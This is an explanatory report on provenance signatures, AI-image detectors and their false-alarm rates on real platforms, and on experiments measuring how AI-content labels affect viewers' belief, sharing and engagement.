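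The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. That advice seems right for courts, where an opponent with money and a motive may attack the record. A picture editor can reasonably use a manifest as one clue if they also contact the photographer. Forging a camera signature for a social feed is hardly worth the trouble at present, since most viewers never see the signature and an unsigned fake spreads just as well. That would change if large platforms began labeling posts "captured with a camera". Forgers would then gain something from a stolen key, and two apps could show opposite notices on the same picture.

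Apple's design avoids at least one of these flaws because the phone signs the timestamps together with the sensor data. However, Reference Image is less than three months old, so outsiders have had far less time to attack it than to attack C2PA.

### Real photos that look synthetic, and the reverse

Microsoft, one of C2PA's founders, evaluated provenance methods in its 2026 report *Media Integrity and Authentication*. The company's summary, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, introduces the term "high-confidence provenance authentication" for cases in which a checker can verify claims about a file's origin and changes with high certainty. This requires either a C2PA manifest that a device or service creates and signs in a highly secure environment, or a durable credential that uses a watermark. Fingerprints do not meet the standard, although they can help a person investigate by hand.

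Microsoft concludes that a conventional offline camera cannot provide high-confidence results and recommends secure hardware in such devices. Both the Pixel 10 and the iPhone 18 Pro have secure hardware that protects the signing key, but only the iPhone's also protects the data coming off the sensor.

The report's second new term, "sociotechnical provenance attacks", covers attempts to make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. The Nikon forgery is an example of the second kind, but the first kind can work without any forgery. Suppose someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph of a politician taking a bribe. The edited copy now has an accurate mark saying that AI changed it. If a platform shortens the mark to "AI", the politician's supporters have a reason to dismiss the picture.

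Microsoft also warns that a visible notice may discourage people from opening the more reliable record behind it. The company wants platforms to show provenance in the feed, distinguish stronger evidence from weaker, and let viewers see where a picture was edited.

Apple has promised to add SynthID watermarks to most pictures edited with its AI tools, depending on the edit. Google's public detector does not distinguish edited images from fully AI-generated ones, so erasing a lamp post from a photo of a protest could make the whole picture look synthetic. If the photographer had used Reference mode, a viewer with an Apple device could compare the two versions and see that only the lamp post was missing.

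## Forensic classifiers outside the laboratory

Most pictures online have neither a camera's signature nor a watermark that a public detector can read. Forensic classifiers are the only automatic check for these pictures, and they often do very well on the collections that researchers use to compare them. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that averaged 95% across eight such collections. The same classifier scored 61% on pictures that had circulated online as evidence for claims about public events. These scores average a classifier's accuracy on AI images and its accuracy on genuine photographs, so random guessing would score 50%.

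### Why good test scores don't carry over

Many of the traces a classifier relies on are in the finest detail of a picture. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail first, so a compressed copy can lose the evidence and still look the same to a person. In an early demonstration, the investigative group Bellingcat compressed ten images generated by Midjourney to between 300 and 500 kilobytes (*Testing AI or Not*, 2023). The detector AI or Not then classified seven of them as real, although it had identified the same seven as AI-generated before compression.

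Researchers mostly train deepfake detectors on cleaner files than those that circulate on social media. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the usual training data with 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes on social media. One standard training set of genuine faces contains sharp images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, while about 87% of the political images were in 720p or 480p, probably because platforms shrink uploads.

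The best detector from a university or government laboratory reached an AUC of 75% on the political images and 74% on the videos. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 50% is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors generally did better, perhaps because their makers update them more often. An older benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, also took its examples from the web but did not concentrate on politics.

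Detectors also have trouble with large images. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) points out that detectors typically work on squares of 224 by 224 pixels, while pictures online can have several million pixels. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as the square, so the software must either shrink it, which blurs the fine detail, or examine only a piece, which may not include the altered part.

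A screenshot of a post includes text and buttons as well as the picture. Yu and colleagues had 126 AI images with surroundings like these. When they cropped the files to the picture alone, detectors that use only pixels caught 5 percentage points more of the images on average, and one of them, AIDE, caught 35% instead of 12%.

Generators also change faster than detectors. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on images posted on X from 2023 to 2025. One called RINE caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025, while its false alarm rate stayed roughly level. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* found average accuracy of 18–30% on three recent commercial generators, including Midjourney version 7.

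One remedy is to retrain classifiers on newer images. *Unmasking deepfakes with AI*, from the Canadian research institute Mila, describes OpenFake, a dataset the institute built for this purpose from 3 million real images and 1 million synthetic ones made with a range of modern generators. Fresh data alone may not be enough, since the classifier that fell from 95% to 61% had trained partly on images from social networks.

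### Tests on pictures from real platforms

Yu and colleagues ran recurring searches of news outlets, fact-checking sites and social posts for suspect pictures. People then checked the evidence for each one, such as a creator's admission or the original photograph. No detector was used to select the images. The resulting dataset contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects.

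The researchers tested 24 detectors on AI images and photographs. The ten that look only at pixels caught 28% of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. Six language models that can read images and specialise in forensics caught 39% and flagged 18%. Eight general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots did best, catching 52% and flagging 6%. The leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and flagged ten of the 638 photographs.

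The general-purpose models have an advantage because they can use knowledge of events and visible watermarks, which have little to do with forensics. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. GPT-5.6 rejected a supposed news picture of a train because it bore the visible watermark of the video generator Sora, then accepted it after the researchers cropped the watermark out. Cropping lowered the general-purpose models' detection rate by an average of 13 percentage points.

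The training data for these models may also have included some of the fakes, or articles debunking them, so the models would probably do worse on a picture made an hour ago.

All ten pixel-based detectors also became worse at ranking fakes above photographs, which changing the threshold cannot fix. The two that did best, B-Free and DDA, come from research that matches the content and processing of real and synthetic training images so that a network cannot learn irrelevant differences between them.

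Detectors usually missed small edits. Yu and colleagues had both the edited and original versions of 20 pictures, and in 17 of these pairs most detectors accepted both versions. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone, and none of the 24 detectors accepted the original and rejected the edit.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* used a much larger sample, with 10,866 images that Community Notes, the volunteer corrections on X, had identified as AI-generated and as many real images that the notes had identified as miscaptioned. Three pixel-based detectors and three general-purpose models caught between 41% and 70% of the AI images and wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the real ones. Some labels are probably wrong, because they came from volunteers who sometimes relied on AI detectors.

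Both studies tested B-Free, which wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine photographs in the first and 28% in the second. The photographs in the first study came from credited sources such as news archives, while those in the second had been posted on X, which probably explains much of the difference. A vendor's single false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the tool will be wrong on pictures from a particular app.

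### False alarms at the scale of a feed

Suppose a platform receives a million images, of which 2% are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 19,000 of the 20,000 synthetic images and 49,000 of the 980,000 genuine ones. Only 19,000 of the 68,000 flags, or about 28%, are correct.

That detector is hypothetical, and it catches fakes better than any detector in the two studies. The table applies the studies' measured rates to the same million images.

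| Detector | AI images caught | Genuine images flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 5% | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Yu and colleagues | 60% | 1.6% | 12,000 | 15,400 | 44% |
| Average of eight general-purpose models, Yu and colleagues | 52% | 5.6% | 10,400 | 54,500 | 16% |
| GPT-5-mini, *The Synthetic Media Shift* | 55% | 15% | 11,000 | 147,600 | 7% |
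| Average of ten pixel-based detectors, Yu and colleagues | 28% | 12% | 5,500 | 113,700 | 5% |

Both studies used pictures that had attracted a fact-check or a correction, which are probably harder to catch than most AI content in a feed. But even if Gemini caught every synthetic image, only 57% of its flags would be correct if it still flagged 1.6% of the genuine ones.

The false alarm rate matters far more. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the hypothetical detector could wrongly flag at most about one genuine image in 460. A test with 638 photographs is too small to confirm a rate that low.

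Platforms have good reasons not to print a classifier's raw score on posts. A viewer who sees "95%" will mistake it for the chance that the picture is fake. Each false alarm also amounts to accusing someone of posting a fake. A visible score would help forgers, who could alter a picture until the number fell.

Detector scores can also discredit authentic images and videos. During the Iran war of 2026, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that he had been killed or maimed. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, reports that users shared a result from the detector Hive giving a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and that some presented it as proof that he was dead. Other pictures of the café confirmed that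 the video was authentic. A filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently misled the detector.

Platforms can set a strict threshold or hedge a label's wording, as Instagram does with "Likely made with AI". China's rules tie the wording of a label to the strength of the evidence.

The same detector can be much more useful to fact-checkers, because the files they receive are already suspect. According to *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026), AI-generated content accounted for about a fifth of the 1,067 fact-checks that the Indian site BOOM published in 2025. If a fifth of the files a fact-checker examines are synthetic, 83% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct.

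### Detectors that anyone can use

Many companies offer a classifier on a public website, separate from the tools that read an AI provider's own watermark. For the NewsGuard audit, Blachez and colleagues took 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war and used AI to make two altered copies of each. One copy had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other was changed in a way that altered its meaning, such as by showing a missile hitting a ship. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest versions of five detectors.

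ScamAI flagged six of the 15 authentic photographs, ZeroGPT flagged three, and AI or Not flagged one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none. Sightengine missed ten of the 15 photographs whose meaning had been altered, while AI or Not caught them all. The tools disagreed most about the light edits, which Hive and Sightengine flagged 27% of the time and ScamAI flagged 93% of the time. ScamAI's co-founder said it deliberately counts any AI filter as manipulation.

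On 35 of the 45 images, at least one of these tools gave a different result from the rest, so someone who tried several to be safe would often end up more confused.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports over 1,000 scans with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many flagged a simple ChatGPT picture of two people laughing, though ChatGPT itself did not. They had more trouble with a picture of a fictional seaside port, possibly because some detectors train mainly on faces. Most classified the White House's doctored picture of an arrested activist as real. The seven tools that could check audio did better on it, and two of them, Sensity and Resemble.ai, identified synthetic voices even after heavy alteration.

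Indicator tested seven image detectors in August 2025, and one outperformed the other six. Such a result is a weak guide to which detector will work best on other images. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* compared how detectors ranked on different collections of images. The correlation between two rankings ranged from 0.01 to 0.87 depending on the pair of collections, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

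Some phones and security apps have detectors too. The phone maker Honor introduced one that warns users of face swaps during video calls, and the security company McAfee introduced one that looks for AI-generated voices in videos. The main attraction of such tools is that they don't rely on the user's suspicion, but, as on platforms, false warnings can outnumber correct ones when fakes are rare. If one video call in 1,000 were fake and the phone wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, its owner would get about ten false warnings for every fake call.

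### Tiplines and expert panels

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit lets people get a classifier's result without having to interpret it. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a fact-checking group, opened the unit in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the national election. According to Meta's *MCA’s WhatsApp Helpline* (2024), people forward a suspicious voice note or video to a WhatsApp number and receive an assessment of whether AI made all or part of it. The sender's app has usually stripped any provenance record by then, but the unit can examine the content itself.

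The tipline had reviewed hundreds of different audio and video files by August 2024, according to the World Economic Forum (2024). India has hundreds of millions of WhatsApp users, so the tipline can check a few doubtful files but cannot screen what people receive. There seems to be no published figure for how quickly it replies.

Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers can submit files to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which began in March 2023. Media forensics specialists run detection tools on each file and interpret the results. WITNESS found that some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases it analysed, because of heavy compression or a lack of similar material in the training data. WITNESS has since set up a regional version in Brazil for the October 2026 election, as its *Reality Check* describes.

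*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes cases the force handled that year. One file, said to show Israeli strikes on a street in Tehran, was a recording of a monitor playing security camera footage. Many detectors look for faces, so they are little use on explosions or fires even when the file is clean. Detectors also did worse on audio in Khmer, Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish, which were missing from their training data.

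The specialists can correct a tool or do its work themselves. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video that was evidence in a legal case against protesters. The experts found that it had reacted to blurred sections and a red circle added to point out a detail, both ordinary edits. In another case, a native Spanish speaker with training in linguistics studied the rhythm and grammar of an alleged recording of Evo Morales, the former Bolivian president, and helped confirm that it was authentic.

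Few people have the expertise to do this, and showing that a recording is authentic takes more work than finding signs of AI. WITNESS does not seem to have published typical turnaround times for the force. Fact-checkers who cannot wait for a panel can use free tools such as the University at Buffalo's *Deepfake-o-Meter*, which offers several published detection methods on one site and which the news agency AFP used for a fact-check in January 2026.

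### YouTube's automatic labels

MacRumors' *YouTube Will Now Automatically Label AI Videos Even When Creators Don't* (2026) reported on 27 May that YouTube uses a classifier to label undeclared AI videos automatically. Viewers see an ordinary AI label, with no score, and don't have to request a check.

YouTube limits the harm from a false alarm in several ways. According to its *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, uploaders receive a notice when the system labels a video, so they can object. YouTube also says that a label alone does not affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. On Instagram, by contrast, a mistaken detection can reduce the uploader's audience.

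YouTube's announcement gives no accuracy figures. The permanent labels it names all rely on records of how a video was made, but YouTube has also said more broadly that creators cannot remove a label if there is "a high degree of confidence it was made with AI". If that ever included a classifier's confidence, someone who uploaded a genuine video could be unable to remove a false label. High classifier scores are sometimes wrong, as the Netanyahu video showed. YouTube could give outsiders a rough idea of its false alarm rate by publishing how many automatic labels uploaders reverse, although dishonest uploaders would inflate the count.

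## Experiments on how labels change what viewers believe

YouTube and other platforms label AI content so that viewers will judge it differently. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether the labels have this effect, mostly with survey experiments. Participants see mock social media posts with or without a label, and the researchers compare the groups' answers. A computer decides at random who sees a label, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the label.

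The studies measure different things, which partly explains why their results seem to conflict. A person may accept that AI made a picture and still believe that the event it shows happened, or doubt the event and share the picture anyway.

### Labels on misleading AI images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments, one with 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and one with 4,356 that December. Each participant saw one post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already called misleading, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with a label in a small banner below the image. After some unrelated tasks, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

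The labels reduced belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a drop of this size moves at most eight to ten people in 100 below any given level of belief. So most people who would have believed the fake without a label would still have believed it with one.

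The wording made some difference:

| Label | Main wording | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" (first experiment) | "media that was generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.14 |
| "False" (first experiment) | "media that has been reviewed by independent fact-checkers" | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" (first experiment) | "media that was altered, manipulated, or fabricated" | −0.27 |
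| Combined label (second experiment) | "generated using artificial intelligence" and "could mislead people" | −0.34 |

In the first experiment, only "Manipulated" had a clearly stronger effect than "AI-Generated". The plain AI label, which is closest to what platforms use, had the weakest effect of the four in the table.

Labels reduced people's stated willingness to share the posts less than they reduced belief, by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. The plain AI label reduced it by 0.04 and 0.07, too little to distinguish from no effect. So a viewer who learns that AI made a picture may believe it less and still share it, perhaps because it is funny or supports their side.

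Participants said the AI labels were the best at explaining how the picture was made. They also said these labels helped them judge whether the post was true, although the plain AI label does not address that. This inference did no harm in the study because every image was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. But platforms also put AI labels on true posts, which the same inference could lead viewers to doubt.

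### Labels on true claims

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true.

In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) varied the origin of the image and the truth of the claim independently. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts each. Each post paired an AI-generated or human-made image with a true or false claim, with six posts for each of the four combinations. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-generated" in the top right corner of every AI image, and a third saw labels with mistakes. For the third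 group, two of every six posts were mislabeled, either as an AI image without a label or a human-made image with one.

Labels reduced belief in claims that came with AI images, whether the claims were true or false. People who saw labels also became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. An old photograph of a flood presented as today's, for example, correctly has no AI label, and some viewers seem to take the missing label as a sign that the post can be trusted. The 2026 version of the study, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, calls this overreliance.

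The harm to true claims may have been small in practice at the time, because the researchers could not find enough true posts with AI pictures online and had to make them by rewriting the captions of false ones. Such posts are probably more common now that news sites and companies illustrate articles with generated images. The loss on miscaptioned photographs is more worrying, because people have been reusing old photographs to deceive since long before AI.

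The researchers also held focus groups with 18 people, who expected labels to help them recognise AI images and avoid deception. The first expectation is reasonable, but avoiding deception also requires fact-checking, because a label only describes how an image was made.

A similar loss of trust occurs with text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample than most of these studies, 3,861 British adults recruited by a survey company from randomly selected postal addresses. In mid-2024 participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by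 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

The label had much less effect on the half of participants who had first read a short, neutral description of generative AI. The reported figures imply a loss of about 0.08 points among them and about 0.24 among the others. At the time, 53% of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or were not sure. If familiarity weakens the reaction, the loss from an AI label may already be smaller than in these experiments.

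*AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release, describes an experiment by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang, two researchers in Beijing. They showed 433 people posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4 had written all the posts, half of them accurate and half false, and some had a red notice at the top warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated true posts about 0.2 points less credible on a five-point scale when they carried the notice, and false posts more credible.

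Lin and Zhang suggest that readers associate AI with objectivity, which makes a confident falsehood more believable, and with coldness, which makes a careful explanation less believable. Another possible explanation is that the label simply made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had used a pretest to select true posts that readers found credible and false posts that readers mostly doubted, so greater uncertainty would push both ratings towards the middle, raising the false posts and lowering the true ones. The label did not help people tell true from false under either explanation, but under the second it would not raise belief in a falsehood that readers already found convincing. The data also date from spring 2024 and cover eight short texts, so they are weak evidence about images.

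People's understanding of "AI-generated" may be part of the problem. Wittenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which the label reduced belief in both true and false news headlines, because readers assumed that AI had invented the whole story. A label that specifies what AI did, such as illustrating an article that a journalist wrote, might reduce belief in the article less.

### People who believe the label and change their minds anyway

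An AI label casts doubt on a picture's value as evidence. It should have less effect on an argument, whose quality depends on its reasons, not on who wrote it.

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant gave an opinion on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then read an AI-written message about it and gave an opinion again. One group was told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, another that a "policy expert" had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

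The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the label group's opinions moved about as much as those of people who saw no label (estimated difference 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the low end of that interval, the label would have removed about 1.7 points, or 18% of the messages' effect. The label also had no clear effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

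This null result is more informative than most because the researchers know that participants noticed the label and believed it. But the word "expert" in the label may have raised trust in the AI, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, which covered subjects on which few people have strong views. People might react differently to a plain "AI-generated" label on a message full of made-up claims. Among older participants, the AI label did reduce persuasion by about 3 points compared with the human label.

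People can also accept a label on an image without changing what they believe. Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found that AI labels on political images made people think humans had done less to create them, whether or not AI had made them. The labels did not change how truthful people thought the images were, or whether they would engage with them. This conflicts with Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that labels reduced belief. The two teams used different images and questions, so each may be right about its own material.

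Video might be harder to discount than text because viewers feel as if they are seeing the event themselves. In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (Liu and Lu, 2026), 617 participants watched an AI-generated video of high or low production quality, with or without a label. The label made the video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on people's willingness to keep using such content. The videos were not meant to deceive, so the result is only indirect evidence about deepfakes.

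Particle.news' *DHS Confirms AI Video Use as White House Post Highlights Gaps* reports that researchers warn that exposing a deepfake does not erase its influence. This is plausible because psychologists have long known that people keep using information after they accept that it was wrong. A viewer may also remember a politician's apparent confession for weeks but forget the small notice beneath it. In most of the label experiments described here, viewers answered questions within minutes, so the results cannot show how quickly a label's effect fades.

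### What labels do to unlabelled pictures

Labelling some content can also make unlabelled content seem more authentic, which is called the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from research on fact-checks, in which warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, May 2026) reports a test of this effect on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each saw twelve posts in Instagram's style. Six had AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated online, and six had real news photographs. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label. For one group it was headed "AI-generated", and for the other "Misleading", with a line explaining that the post contained AI media and might mislead. For each post, participants answered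 "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?", and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

The "AI-generated" label lowered an image's rating by 0.091 and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.093, each about 0.27 standard deviations. The two effects were indistinguishable, which suggests that people treat any notice as a reason for caution. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much as ratings of labelled images fell. The 95% confidence interval for this spillover runs from 0.006 to 0.031, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

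The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The second figure was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to show whether the two rises differ. A spillover limited to real photographs would be a benefit, since they deserve more trust.

*The Unintended Consequences* also found, with a much larger sample, that labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

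Sanderson and colleagues found that labels had a total effect close to zero because two effects cancelled out. Labels taught people to read a missing label as a sign that a human made the picture, but they also made people more suspicious of pictures in general. The German figure may likewise reflect a larger gain in trust, partly offset by suspicion. If so, the spillover could easily differ between platforms and over time.

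It is also reasonable for viewers to trust unlabelled pictures somewhat more. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of them. That leaves about 13 AI pictures among the 93 without labels, so an unlabelled picture has a 14% chance of being AI-generated, down from 20%. Viewers go wrong when they overestimate how many AI pictures the platform labels. A viewer who assumes that it labels 90% of them would put the chance at about 2%. A platform might reduce the harm by stating plainly how many it misses.

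### How many AI images a platform must label to break even

If labelled fakes lose credibility and unlabelled fakes gain it, labelling too few could make AI images more believable on average. Let *c* be the share of AI images that carry a label, *d* the fall in perceived authenticity for a labelled image, and *s* the rise for an unlabelled one. The average change across all AI images is

(1 − *c*) × *s* − *c* × *d*

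This is zero when *c* = *s* / (*s* + *d*). If *s* is one fifth of *d*, the break-even share is one in six. A platform must then label more than one in six AI images to lower their average perceived authenticity; labeling fewer raises it.

The German figures (*d* = 0.092 and *s* = 0.019) give nearly the same result. Labelling 100 of 1,000 AI images would raise their average rating by about 0.008, and labelling 333 would lower it by about 0.018.

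The answer depends heavily on the spillover, which is the less certain of the two numbers:

| Assumed rise for unlabelled AI images | Where it comes from | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | Unlabelled AI images only, not significant | 11% |
| 0.019 | All unlabelled images | 17% |
| 0.006 to 0.031 | 95% confidence interval for all unlabelled images | 6% to 25% |
| One third of the direct effect | Earlier experiments with fact-checked headlines | 25% |

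In Indicator's test in March 2026, Instagram labelled 14% of the files, below the central estimate. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of deepfakes in ordinary feeds, above every row in the table, but their sample was small and the true share could be 20%. These shares count labels on posts, and a label that a viewer overlooks has the same effect as no label. If half of viewers overlooked the labels but still believed that the platform labels AI images, 33% coverage would have the same effect as 17%, the break-even point.

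The calculation assumes that the spillover stays the same however few images carry a label, but a platform with no labels has no spillover. In the German experiment, half of the AI images had labels. If the spillover is proportional to coverage, it is 0.019 at 50% coverage and 0.0038 at 10%. The average change is then *c* × (0.038 × (1 − *c*) − 0.092), which is negative at every level of coverage above zero, so there would be no break-even point and labelling would always make AI images less believable on average.

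The truth probably lies between these two cases. Someone who scrolls past 50 AI images a day on a platform that labels a tenth of them sees about five labels, which may be enough to suggest that the platform checks. An occasional user might see none for days. A proper estimate would need an experiment that varies the share of labelled images across its full range, and none seems to have been published.

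The calculation also assumes that people see labelled and unlabelled AI images equally often, and that both kinds do equal harm. In practice a cartoonist will tick the disclosure box, while someone faking a bank's emergency announcement will strip the marks. A platform could then pass the break-even point by labelling thousands of harmless pictures, and the few dangerous fakes without labels would still look slightly more authentic than before. The share of deceptive images that carry labels therefore matters more than the share of all AI images that do.

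Ratings of real photographs also rise, which counts in favour of labelling. If a platform labelled 10% of AI images and unlabelled AI images gained 0.011, the average rating of AI images would hardly change. Real photographs would gain 0.024, so viewers would separate the two kinds slightly better. At 50% coverage, the average rating of AI images would fall by about 0.04, and the gap between real photographs and AI images would widen by about 0.065. On this measure, labels help at every level of coverage, provided that real photographs gain at least as much as unlabelled AI images.

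That measure is fairer to labels, since they are meant to help people tell fakes from photographs, not doubt everything. But it also counts trust in a real picture as a success when the caption is false. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the false claims in such posts became more believable. A platform that labels AI images well will still need fact-checks for genuine photographs with false captions.

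### Labels for real photographs and for signed records

A platform could reduce the implied authenticity effect by also labelling pictures that someone has checked. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to the headline experiments, in which adding a "Verified" label to some true headlines stopped unlabelled headlines from gaining credibility, presumably because readers could see that those headlines had not been checked. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a label such as "Human-made" on pictures.

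The result may not carry over to photographs. The "Verified" label meant that a fact-checker had confirmed the claim, but a camera's signature shows only where the picture came from. A notice that reads "Captured with a camera", which YouTube has used in video descriptions, could make a false caption more believable. Signed photographs are also so rare that most users would seldom see the notice and would have little reason to learn that an unlabelled picture is merely unchecked.

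Few researchers have studied how viewers respond to Content Credentials themselves. The main study is from 2023, by Kevin Feng and colleagues, including Andy Parsons of Adobe. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found detailed provenance information lowered trust, especially in media that might deceive. That is the intended effect, but the finding concerns people who have already seen the record, so it does not show how many would notice a "cr" pin in a feed, open it and understand the list of edits.

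Chen and colleagues tested how much a label should explain. They showed 105 university students AI-generated images with one of three labels. The shortest stated only that the image was AI-generated. The second added a description of the image and the model that had made it, and the longest also warned that the image might not represent real events. Students rated the longest label 0.7 points clearer than the shortest on a five-point scale, and 1.1 points more informative. But the longest label did not change how much they believed the images or how likely they were to share them.

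A student sample of this size could easily miss a modest effect. The study also cannot show whether any of the three labels worked, because it included no unlabeled AI images. It does suggest that a platform can explain more without driving people away. When asked what they wanted to know, 40% of the students mentioned technical details such as the model, and 24% wanted to know whether AI had made all or only part of the picture. Content Credentials can include both facts, which do not fit in a two-word label.

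### From a survey to a small icon in a feed

In a survey experiment, participants look at one post at a time, know that questions will follow, and have no next video to move on to. Höltervennhoff and colleagues even told participants that their task was to identify false claims. These conditions make people much more likely to notice a label than they would be in a feed. Even so, some participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues said they had missed the banner at first, although it was directly below the only picture they had to look at.

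A label's average effect shrinks in proportion as fewer people notice it. Suppose the plain AI label lowers belief by 0.14 standard deviations in a survey, and a tenth as many people notice it in a feed. The average effect across everyone who scrolls past would be 0.014 standard deviations, which is too small for any of these experiments to detect. The tenth is only an illustration, because nobody outside the platforms knows the real figure. Pawelczyk and colleagues have since used eye-tracking to study whether people overlook labels or see them without taking in what they mean. A larger label helps only if people are overlooking it.

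The published data from live platforms measure how often people tap a label, not whether it changes what they believe. Very few people who see Instagram's "AI info" label tap it, although about 4% of the labelled items received at least one tap or other action in October 2024. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, the rate was about 320 per 100,000 appearances, roughly fifty times Instagram's. Meta does not explain the gap. Threads had far fewer labelled items, and its users may be more inclined to read what surrounds a picture. If label placement explains part of the difference, redesigning the label could help Instagram's users more than rewording it.

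A label may work even if viewers don't tap it, since they can get the main point of "AI-generated" at a glance. But Instagram's "AI info" is vaguer than any label Wittenberg, Pawelczyk and their colleagues tested, so their results are weaker evidence about it than about wording such as TikTok's "Contains AI-generated media."

Labels may also become less effective as viewers get used to them. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person one unfamiliar label once, but a regular user of TikTok or Instagram may see dozens in a day. Earlier research found that the effect of warnings tends to decline with repetition. Labelling every AI-made cartoon and holiday card could therefore make people less attentive to a label on a faked news picture.

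A label's effect on engagement may matter more to the person posting than its effect on belief. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments at Copenhagen Business School. Almost 700 participants saw posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. For emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower under the "AI-generated" label than under the "human-made" one, and 24 points lower under "AI-enhanced". For informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

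These losses are far larger than the negligible change in sharing that Wittenberg and colleagues found for a plain AI label. The Copenhagen researchers compared AI labels with a "human-made" label rather than with an unlabelled post, so some of the gap may come from people liking the human label. They also tested personal posts, where viewers expect to connect with a real person, while the American experiments used false news pictures that people might share for other reasons.

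If engagement falls even half as much on a real platform, influencers who disclose their use of AI will get less engagement than those who hide it. Platforms also have an incentive to keep AI use out of sight, because they earn money from engagement. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, argues that many platforms deliberately make AI labels easy to overlook. His study doesn't test that claim, but it found that the loss of engagement was about 13 points smaller when people saw a post before learning that AI had enhanced it. That would give platforms a reason to prefer late labels, such as a notice that appears only in an expanded description.

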